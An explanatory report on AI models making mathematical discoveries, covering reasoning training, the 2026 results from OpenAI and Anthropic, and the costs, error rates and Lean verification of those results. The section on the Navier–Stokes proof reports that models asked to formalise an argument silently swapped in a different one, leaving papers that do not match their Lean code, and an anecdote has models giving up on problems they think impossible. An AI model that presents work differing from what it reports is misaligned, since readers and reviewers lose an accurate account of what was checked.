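The sphere problem in the table is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, the record was 592. Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve place 593 spheres and scored each attempt by adding up the overlaps. Two spheres of radius 1 overlap if their centres are less than 2 apart, so a pair at a distance of 1.9 adds 0.1. The search could then reduce the total gradually towards zero, whereas a scorer that only accepted or rejected arrangements would have given almost every attempt the same result.

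Proofs are harder to score this way. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that theorem proving falls outside FunSearch's scope because it is unclear how to provide a rich enough score. A proof checker would have given the flawed proof that Wiles announced in 1993 a zero, the same score as a blank page. If every stored attempt scores zero, the search can only pick among them at random.

Awarding points for each lemma proved would reward easy lemmas whether or not they led anywhere. A useful score would have had to rise sharply for Wiles's reformulation of 1991, which brought him much closer to a proof, and give some credit to his failed work on Flach's method, which contained something worth keeping. Judging the value of these steps takes much of the understanding that the search was supposed to work without.

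## Hours of machine reasoning in place of years of thought

A model can work on a proof without a scorer if it judges its own half-finished steps. It writes out a line of reasoning, notes whether it looks promising, and continues or turns back. It keeps what it learns in its context or in saved files. Such runs lasted seconds in 2024 and days by the summer of 2026. They are the most serious candidate for the substitute that premise 4 rules out.

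### How models learned to reason at length

Early chat models began their answers at once. Asking them to work step by step helped, but people seldom write down their false starts, so a model trained to imitate human text rarely stopped to check itself. Reinforcement learning changed that. The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, and the model writes several attempts at each, with reasoning first and an answer at the end. A right answer earns a reward r of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. In the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025 for its R1 models, each attempt then gets the factor

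A = (r − average r) / (standard deviation of r)

where the average and the standard deviation cover all the attempts at the same problem. As in TTT-Discover, training makes attempts with a positive factor more likely and those with a negative factor less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one gets about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

The reward depends mainly on the final answer and includes no bonus for long reasoning. But attempts in which the model rechecked a step or dropped a failing approach were right more often, so training made those habits more common. In DeepSeek's experiment, the average response grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, while the score on a hard American school competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Training stored the habit of checking in the model's weights, but the weights will not retain anything the model works out in a later run.

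By July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model could work for as long as contestants get at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is two sessions of four and a half hours. It used no internet, code or proof checker, according to a discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025). A participant there noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew how many tokens the model wrote. Another thread, *openai claiming gold medal results* (2025), gives its score as 35 out of 42, with the sixth problem unsolved. Three former medallists graded its answers. A year earlier, AlphaProof had needed two to three days of extra training per problem.

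Olympiad problems have short solutions that somebody already knows. First Proof, a set of ten research problems, was closer to real work because experts had only recently solved them and at least two had been open for years. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and published the attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* in February 2026. Experts thought at least five were probably correct, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI tests new model on challenging math proofs, achieving partial success*, an automated news summary. They also thought another attempt was correct at first but later judged it wrong.

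### Unit distances and ciphers

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points allow at most five such pairs, which form two equilateral triangles with a shared side. Suitably scaled square grids give a number of pairs that grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any positive δ, the number stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved this. The disproof means that for some fixed positive δ, arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs exist for infinitely many n.

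OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, says that the disproof turned up while the company was evaluating the model. It lists five papers that followed from the work, including one that refutes another well-known conjecture for the real numbers. That is good evidence that experts found the result important. But it gives no running time, token count or cost, so the case is of little use for judging how much reasoning a discovery takes.

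In two results from July, Anthropic researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in HAWK, a digital signature scheme intended to withstand quantum computers, and in a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, reports that the model worked for 60 hours in total, at an estimated cost of about $100,000. Neither flaw affects computers in use today.

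A model writing a single stream of text at 100 tokens a second would produce about 22 million tokens in the 60 hours. At the total cost of $100,000, that would be over $4,600 per million tokens, far more than developers charge. Most of the money therefore probably went to running several agents at once or processing long contexts repeatedly.

The human prompts contained hardly any mathematics. In one, the person wrote that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". In others, the person refused to let the model switch to an easier target and told it to find something worth publishing. Willison describes this as encouragement, and it mostly was. But the person also did part of a researcher's job by holding out for a problem of the right difficulty.

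### Ten results for about $2,000

On 1 August OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. It chose problems that, it said, had seen no progress on the main result for at least ten years. In one of them, Erdős problem 183, every pair in a set of points is joined by a line in one of k colours, and no triangle may have three sides of the same colour. The largest possible set has 5 points with two colours and 16 with three. The model proved that this maximum grows faster than any fixed number raised to the power k.

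Reports differ on how much the solutions cost. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, understood OpenAI to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem. OpenAI's page puts "the total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems" at roughly $2,000 at Sol model prices, which most naturally means $2,000 for all ten, or about $200 each.

Even ten times that cost would be trivial next to a mathematician's salary, but the figure covers only the search for solutions. People then prepared the manuscripts with the same model, and the model translated each argument into Lean. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) found a running time of one week in the data attached to the Lean files, but that may be the time for the translation, not the discovery. Willison also noticed that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other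 problems the model had tried and failed to solve.

The claim of a ten-year standstill also drew an objection. One of the results is that non-sofic groups exist, which answers a central question about whether finite structures can approximate every infinite group. The mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that two recent papers showed people had still been making progress. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to credit the ideas in those papers properly in their own paper, but that the publicity around it didn't give proper credit.

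### Claude and the zeros of the zeta function

The Riemann zeta function starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s. The values of s that make the function zero determine how the prime numbers are spread out. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, every zero has a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that the real part is always exactly 1/2, so that all these zeros lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them.

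Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an unreleased version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked it to attempt the hypothesis itself. The model first tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents (separate runs of the model with their own tasks), which carried out thousands of numerical checks on known zeros. The work took two sessions and 31 million output tokens. Sumner mostly contributed messages such as "keep going".

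Two of the subagents developed the main ideas, and 13 more contributed to them. Another 30 tried to find new ideas and failed, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. Subagents also looked for counterexamples, proved the result again from scratch, and downloaded 54 papers to check whether it was already known. Two Anthropic mathematicians then studied the proof, two outside experts examined the paper at short notice, and Claude worked with another Anthropic employee to produce a version of the proof that Lean accepts. The literature search may still have missed something. The post originally credited four mathematicians for one line of earlier work, and Anthropic later added a fifth, Aryan.

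Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* points out that the Riemann hypothesis is no closer to a proof, but calls the result AI's first major advance on the distribution of primes.

It is harder to say whether this run accumulated understanding as Wiles did. Anthropic doesn't explain whether the 650 failures contributed anything to the second attempt. If they didn't, the success looks more like the result of a new, independent attempt than like Wiles's return to an approach he had improved by accident. The proof combines a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri with recent work by others, who built on methods from 1973. It therefore draws on decades of slow understanding, which the model received as published text.

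### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI put 722 manuscripts online, all from one unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes companion arguments, consequences or alternative proofs, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The table combines OpenAI's figures with a tally published four days later in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The approximate numbers of families are calculated from the tally's percentages.

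| | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems put to the model | about 4,000 |
| Families of results | 372 |
| Families with a claimed full solution | 63% (about 234) |
| Families with special cases solved | 27% (about 100) |
| Main results with a complete Lean proof | 42% (about 156) |
| Manuscripts published | 722 |
| Withdrawn | 3 |
| Repaired by 10 October | 14 |

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing for an average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this takes 1 to 20 million tokens and costs $100 to $1,000. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. This was much simpler than the swarm of agents the company had used on the Navier–Stokes equations in September.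 *New Math from OpenAI*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes a line from the prompt telling the model that it was meant to solve the problem even if the problem was open.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, replied that people should treat the single-agent claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. The claim matters here because single prompts and ordinary thinking time suggest that the model's weights stayed fixed. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results.

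The three-hour average also leaves out the failures. If the model spent as long on every problem it received, the total was about 12,000 hours, or 32 for each published family. At the prices Leech and colleagues estimate, each family cost between about $1,100 and $11,000, which is still very cheap. The 9% success rate is also uncertain. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the manuscripts are those the company judged significant enough to publish, so the model may have solved some lesser problems too. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would show what kind of problem a few hours of reasoning can't yet solve.

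One of the claimed proofs is of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whom Zvi quotes, writes that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, has worked towards proving it for as long as he has known her. The average run took only three hours, but the model had probably read her papers and those of her colleagues in training, so it could start from their results.

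### Withdrawals, repairs and what Lean checks

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two relied on a construction from that paper.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the number of withdrawals was still three at the end of November. OpenAI had corrected other papers whose mistakes invalidated their conclusions. The count is encouraging, since many mathematicians would enjoy finding an error, but it is only a lower bound. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He worries most about the results without Lean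 proofs, which are the majority.

Some of the papers are very hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some texts AI slop that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had sent them. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted about the release did not vouch for the results. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* quotes the group's view that publication is only a first step towards human understanding.

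A Lean proof removes most doubts about the logic by confirming that the conclusion follows from the definitions in the file. A person still has to confirm that those definitions express the original problem, and nobody had done so for the release as a whole when Leech and colleagues wrote. The written paper may also contain a different argument from the Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof did not correspond to the text. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

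### A result from outside the standard procedure

In the most celebrated paper in the release, which is 199 pages long, the model proves that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, it also has none with a real part between 0 and 1/8, so all the zeros in the critical strip must lie in its middle three quarters. Earlier mathematicians had excluded only a sliver at each edge, which became thinner higher up the strip. Claude's result in August concerned how many zeros lie on the central line, whereas this one limits how far any zero can be from that line.

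There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and a standard formula estimates this number. Ignoring smaller factors, the new theorem limits the error in this estimate to about 10²¹, which is 10²⁴ to the power 7/8. The full Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about 10¹².

Mathematicians call the result a quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that a human who proved it would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". The result has a Lean proof, which somebody outside OpenAI has replicated. The formal statement is unlikely to differ from the claim, because it is only nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function.

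The zeta proof is the clearest case of a major discovery by an AI system, but it is weaker evidence about memory than the other results because OpenAI produced it outside its standard procedure, as it did a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class of objects. Leech and colleagues infer that the zeta proof took far more than three hours. People also edited the paper to make it readable. Without an account of the procedure, we can't rule out that OpenAI first trained the model on related problems, or that the model saved notes over many sessions. The August results and the October results that followed the standard procedure are less impressive but bear more directly on whether a frozen model can make discoveries.

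### Converting tokens into years

Claude's 31 million tokens can be turned into human time by treating them as inner speech. With 0.75 words to a token, 150 words a minute and 2,000 hours to a working year, they come to

31,000,000 × 0.75 / 150 = 155,000 minutes ≈ 2,580 hours ≈ 1.3 working years

On the same assumptions, the 1 to 20 million tokens of an average October result equal between two weeks and ten months of human thought. By the earlier estimate, Wiles's eight years equal 144 million tokens, and Claude's run used a little over a fifth of that.

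The conversion is very rough, partly because it relies on a speaking rate. Much of a mathematician's thinking is in pictures, symbols or half-formed hunches, and inner speech can be far more condensed than talking. In 1990 the psychologist Rodney Korba estimated that inner speech can be equivalent to more than 4,000 spoken words a minute. At that rate, Claude's 31 million tokens would equal less than 100 hours of inner speech.

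Many of Claude's tokens also went into code, commands and repeated checks rather than thought, and half of the subagents contributed no new ideas. But the count of output tokens leaves out reading, and a model can read a paper in seconds that would take a person a week.

Each subagent's line of thought was also much shorter than the combined token count suggests. Divided evenly among 60 subagents, 31 million tokens come to about 520,000 each, or 43 hours of speech. That is closer to sixty people working for a week than to one person working for over a year. Premise 1 is about understanding that builds up in stages, which sixty people working in parallel for a week may not achieve.

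### Errors that feed on themselves

A model that reasons for hours has more chances to go wrong than one giving a short answer, so checking its work matters much more. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a fatal mistake at each step. If the mistakes are independent, the whole proof is right with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the model finds and repairs nine mistakes in ten, the probability rises to about 90%.

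The calculation's weak point is its assumption that errors are independent. A model reads its own earlier output as part of its context, so one mistake can cause others. In a 2025 experiment, Akshit Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns and planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more often the models got the next step wrong, and larger models were affected too. Models trained to reason before answering largely avoided the effect. This is encouraging, but every step of an addition task can be redone from scratch. A false lemma early in a proof is harder to notice, and after compaction the summary may keep the lemma but omit the argument that would have revealed the error.

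Separate checkers help only if they don't share the mistake. Claude's 13 validators had fresh contexts but the same weights, so a misconception from training could have got past all of them. The Lean proof is therefore better evidence.

The sign error in the October release spread from one paper to two others, and more of the papers depend on each other. For example, the claimed 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the release. Nobody had confirmed either result when Leech and colleagues wrote. Human mathematicians also build on each other's work, but usually after others have had time to read it.

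### Reliability at 50% and at 80%

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how their reliability falls as tasks get longer. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This 50% time horizon is the time the task takes a person, not how long the model runs. In December 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

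The gap between Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons is larger than a constant risk of error would produce. If the model had the same small chance of failing in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32), or 93 minutes. The measured figure was much lower, presumably because some short tasks are hard for the model for reasons unrelated to their length.

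Both horizons have grown quickly since. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and warns that METR's current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. The UK AI Security Institute estimated from its own tests that the 80% horizon for cyber tasks was doubling about every 4.7 months. Neither figure transfers directly to mathematics, where a month of human work may produce only one page.

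Low reliability matters less when failures are easy to recognise. Results were published for only about 9% of the October model's problems, but the failed runs don't make the Lean proofs among those results any less certain. Where no program can check the answer, somebody has to separate the good attempts from the bad, and an expert may need months to read an attempt that a machine produced in three hours.

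## Many parallel attempts against sustained depth

When a program can recognise a correct answer, a low success rate is mainly a question of cost, because the developer can simply run the model again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% in ten attempts, 63% in 100, and more than 99% in 500. A model can start afresh on a problem 500 times without tiring, which no mathematician can do. Making many attempts is therefore another candidate for the substitute that premise 4 rules out.

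The formula fails when the attempts share a blind spot, as copies of one model may because they have the same weights. For example, a model might have an average success rate of 1% per attempt across 100 problems. If its chance is 1% on every problem, 1,000 attempts at each will very probably solve all 100. But if its chance is 10% on ten of the problems and zero on the other 90, no number of attempts will solve more than ten.

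Researchers can tell these cases apart by measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), by Bradley Brown and colleagues, was an early argument for making many attempts. On a set of software repairs, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%. When no program could check the answers, Brown's team had to choose one by majority vote or with a scoring model, and the gains levelled off after a few hundred attempts. Newer models beat those scores in one attempt, but they still need a checker to benefit fully from many attempts.

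### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare base models with versions trained to reason at length. Most were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained versions did better with a single attempt, but as the number of attempts (k) rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On one benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

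Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school problems the base model had solved, and found at least one sound argument for 24 of the 25 problems. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to use good arguments it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Training a model on a stronger model's output widened that range.

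Others disputed this. Xumeng Wen and colleagues argued later in 2025 that pass@k gives base models credit for right answers with faulty reasoning, and that trained models outperform them when the reasoning must also be right. A team at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual, a method it called ProRL, and reported that the model then solved problems on which its base version had failed at every attempt. The dispute continued in June 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* defended the view that training can take a model beyond its base version.

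Whether an ability is "already there" depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, given an astronomically large number of attempts, choosing tokens at random would eventually produce any correct argument. So the two sides partly disagree about which probabilities are too small to count. For a long proof, a change in probability can matter as much as a new ability. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and training raises the chance of finding each from 0.1 to 0.5. The chance of finding all ten in a row rises from 1 in 10 billion to about 1 in 1,000, which makes it practical to find the proof through repeated attempts.

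### A ten-step proof

The same proof becomes much easier, without any training, if the attempts can share their progress. As in evolutionary search, saving each success means that no single attempt has to find every step. With a 0.1 chance of getting each of the ten steps right, separate attempts at the whole proof succeed only once in ten billion tries. But suppose a checker confirms each correct step as soon as an attempt produces it, and a program adds that step to the context of every later attempt. Each step then takes 1/0.1 = 10 tries on average, so all ten take about 100.

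Running agents in parallel can make this faster. If 100 agents try the current step at once, the probability that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 99.997%, so ten rounds will almost always be enough. Adding more agents can't reduce the number of rounds below ten unless some of them guess several steps at once.

The example assumes that a checker can recognise each correct step separately. If the checker also accepts 5% of wrong steps, each try has a 0.1 chance of producing a right step and a 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 chance of producing a wrong step that is accepted. An accepted step is then right only 69% of the time, and ten accepted steps are all right only 2.4% of the time. Lean makes such errors very rare, but it can check only what somebody has stated precisely. It cannot accept or reject a hunch that a problem about elliptic curves is really about two rings.

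The example also assumes that the route is known. Most true statements don't help prove the theorem, but a proof checker accepts their proofs anyway. Suppose each of the ten stages offers five provable statements worth trying, only one of which leads to the theorem, and nobody can tell which until the end. That gives 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, routes. Exploring them all would take about 122 million tries, even with a perfect checker. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to work out what the key lemmas should say than to prove them. Much of what Wiles built up over the years was a sense of which statements were worth proving. Sharing verified steps can replace that sense only if a person or program can tell which steps matter.

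### Calculations that nobody can split up

The minimum of ten rounds is an example of a more general limit. Computer scientists call a calculation inherently serial if extra processors can't speed it up much, because each step needs the result of the one before. Suppose someone starts with 2 and repeatedly squares the number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 323, which gives 2, 4, 16, 256, 290, 120 and so on. A second person can't help by starting in the middle, because nobody knows the middle number yet.

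In 1999 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest published a puzzle of this kind, with a huge divisor and about 80 trillion squarings, and expected it to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, finished it in 2019 after about three and a half years on an ordinary computer. A thousand computers would have been no faster. Rivest could get the answer quickly because he knew the divisor's factors, which allow a shortcut.

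Yuxi Liu and colleagues apply this idea to AI in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025). They argue that some important problems need long chains of dependent steps, which no amount of parallel computing can replace. A language model can carry out such a chain only by writing intermediate results and reading them back. The argument is plausible, but it relies on an unproven assumption in complexity theory. Rivest's shortcut also shows that a problem can look serial only because the solver lacks an insight.

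If Liu and colleagues are right, thousands of short attempts can't always replace one long one. This doesn't support premise 2, however. Fabrot's computer had to run for years, but to resume it needed only the latest number and a count of the squarings so far. A long chain of reasoning needs continuity, which saved text can sometimes provide, so the reasoner doesn't necessarily have to change.

### OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes equations

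The largest known attempt to combine parallel work with depth concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to fluids. The open question was whether a fluid that starts out smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, known as blow-up. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution to each. A solution could prove either that blow-up never happens (statement A or B) or that it can (statement C or D).

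On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of statements C and D of the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that shrinks, stretches and spins faster without limit, although its total energy stays finite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found the proof.

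OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour came from work by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had actually solved a related problem. OpenAI set its model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. Its agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message other agents in their group. The researchers suggested statements A and B to some groups and C and D to others.

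They also tried easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion). Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and showed that such a fluid can blow up with no outside force. The result surprised the researchers, who decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution.

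The researchers encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, they used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and wrote new prompts based on them. The group that found the proof had received such guidance. OpenAI also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model that became available during the run.

The successful group had roughly 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Those 88 hours include the work on Euler, so the agents had at most about 38 hours to build on the Euler solution. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to produce and check a Lean proof.

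The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving Navier–Stokes, out of 4.9 million messages and 300 billion tokens for all the problems. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million, but OpenAI has not disclosed what the internal model costs to run.

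If 10,000 agents wrote all 130 billion tokens, each wrote an average of 13 million. That is about 25 times as many as each subagent wrote in Claude's work on the zeta function, or about half a working year of inner speech by the earlier conversion. There was only one message for every 48,000 tokens, so the agents seem to have worked for long stretches between messages. Because the run combined many agents with sustained work by each, it can't show what many agents would achieve without that depth.

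### Numbers, shared text, new weights and people

OpenAI hasn't said how many of the 10,000 agents contributed to the proof, or how smaller groups did on the same problem. The Euler solution took 100 agents 50 hours, or 5,000 agent-hours, which suggests that important results don't always need thousands of agents.

The text the agents shared (the messages, the Euler solution and the collected insights) is the part of the run that most resembles the ten-step example. It counts against premise 2 because agents could use partial results they had not worked out themselves. But OpenAI doesn't mention checking intermediate steps in Lean during the search. If it didn't check them, the agents had to judge one another's unfinished arguments, as human colleagues do.

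It is also unclear how much mathematics came from the Euler solution. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's, but Bubeck said OpenAI's Euler solution used totally different means from theirs. If both statements are right, the Euler solution may have mattered mainly because it led OpenAI to move its agents.

The change of weights is harder to interpret, because OpenAI says only that the replacement model had trained further. If that training included the agents' work on Euler, the system was lastingly changed by its own research, as premise 2 requires. If it didn't, the new model was probably more skilled but knew about the earlier work only from text. OpenAI also says it can't rule out that anonymised data from Buckmaster and Alpöge's use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. In any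 case, the weights changed during the run, so the run is not a clean counterexample to the strong version of the argument.

OpenAI's account doesn't credit its researchers with any of the mathematics, but they made decisions that a research leader would make. They set an easier problem, recognised the value of its solution, and concentrated their resources on one target. The rumour also helped, because it suggested that problems of this difficulty were within reach. The agents also had much of the approach already, since Quanta Magazine reports that the proof relied heavily on a strategy that two Spanish mathematicians had developed over several years.

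One run can't show how much each of these contributed, because OpenAI changed them together and published no comparison. It may not be possible to divide the credit into percentages. In the ten-step example, success within 100 tries depends on both the repeated tries and the sharing, so either could be credited with nearly all of it.

A useful experiment would repeat the run with one thing changed at a time, for example without passing insights between groups, with the original weights throughout, or with 100 agents working for longer. Yuksekgonul and colleagues similarly removed the archive and the training from their system in turn. Repeating the Navier–Stokes run several times would cost millions of dollars, but the Euler run probably used only about 1% as many agent-hours, so it would be a much cheaper place to start.

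### The mismatch between the paper and the Lean proof

The Lean proof is the main reason to believe the theorem. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) thought the proof was technically correct, but they had learned very little from the 166-page manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians who tested AlphaEvolve, said, "The paper is not written for humans."

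*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives two examples of the mismatch between the manuscript and the Lean code. In one, the manuscript takes a function F and solves an equation for another function, φ. It then claims a limit on the size of φ and its first m derivatives that depends only on F and its first m + 4 derivatives. The closest Lean theorem uses m + 5, so it assumes more about F and proves a weaker result.

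The difference arises because the manuscript and the code use different arguments. Both sum infinitely many terms, one for each pair of whole numbers k, but the terms shrink like 1/|k|³ in the manuscript and like 1/|k|⁴ in the code, which takes one more derivative. The other mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure, where both the inequality and the method of proof differ.

Bastounis and colleagues use a much simpler example to show how this can happen. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true, but the proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x + 1)(x − 1)². When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it used the right factors, and Lean accepted the result. Requiring a model to revise its code until Lean accepts it encourages the model to repair or replace an argument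 along the way.

They say that the Lean code establishes the theorem but leaves the argument in OpenAI's manuscript unchecked, and that the manuscript needs ordinary peer review. They don't claim that it contains an error. But a person or an agent who takes the bound with m + 4 derivatives from the manuscript relies on a step that Lean has not verified. To get the benefit of the ten-step example, researchers would have to share the Lean statements themselves.

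By late November Buckmaster and Alpöge had claimed a stronger result, blow-up with no outside force, but had not released a numerical certificate their proof depends on, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

### Repeated attempts on 68 Erdős problems

Epoch AI's work on problems posed or popularised by Erdős gives better evidence about repetition because it includes the failures. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose what he considered the most interesting and difficult of the 652 still open. His selection became 68 conjectures in Lean, each of which a model could solve by proving or disproving it. In the main test, five models each made one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

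Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and several versions of the agent. This raised the number solved from two to five.

| Erdős problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

More attempts do not fully explain the increase. The model had already solved problem 1 in the main test, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because the solution cost more than $300. They had underestimated the model's prices, so its failed attempts in that test actually cost between $545 and $572. The solution to problem 548 cost $363, well below the cost of the first attempt, so the model probably solved it because it had a second or third try. The solution to problem 571 cost $617, more than the first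 attempt could have cost, so it may have needed a longer run.

Epoch AI also completed 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures, and none succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 172 failures in a row would be unlikely unless that chance was below about 1.7%. At 1.7%, it would take about 40 attempts on one conjecture to have an even chance of solving it, and Epoch AI made between two and five on each. The results therefore don't show whether the model is unable to solve these conjectures or has a very small chance of solving them on each attempt. They do show that the problems differed greatly in difficulty for the model. It could reliably solve two, most were far out of reach, and only three were in the narrow range where a few more attempts or a larger budget could matter.

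The attempts sometimes produced different arguments for the same problem. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought the six solutions to problem 74 contained three distinct arguments, as did the four solutions to problem 126. The two solutions to problem 1 were essentially the same.

The agent could also save notes and hand tasks to subagents. In tests on another set of open conjectures, an agent with these features and a library of papers had done no better than a basic one. Notes may help more on longer projects, but nothing here suggests they made up for missing skill.

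The additional attempts brought the total cost to over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the main test. The task was hard partly because models had to write every proof in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the 18-page disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mostly because the library lacked a deep theorem that the disproof relied on. A model might find a proof and then use up its budget while formalising it.

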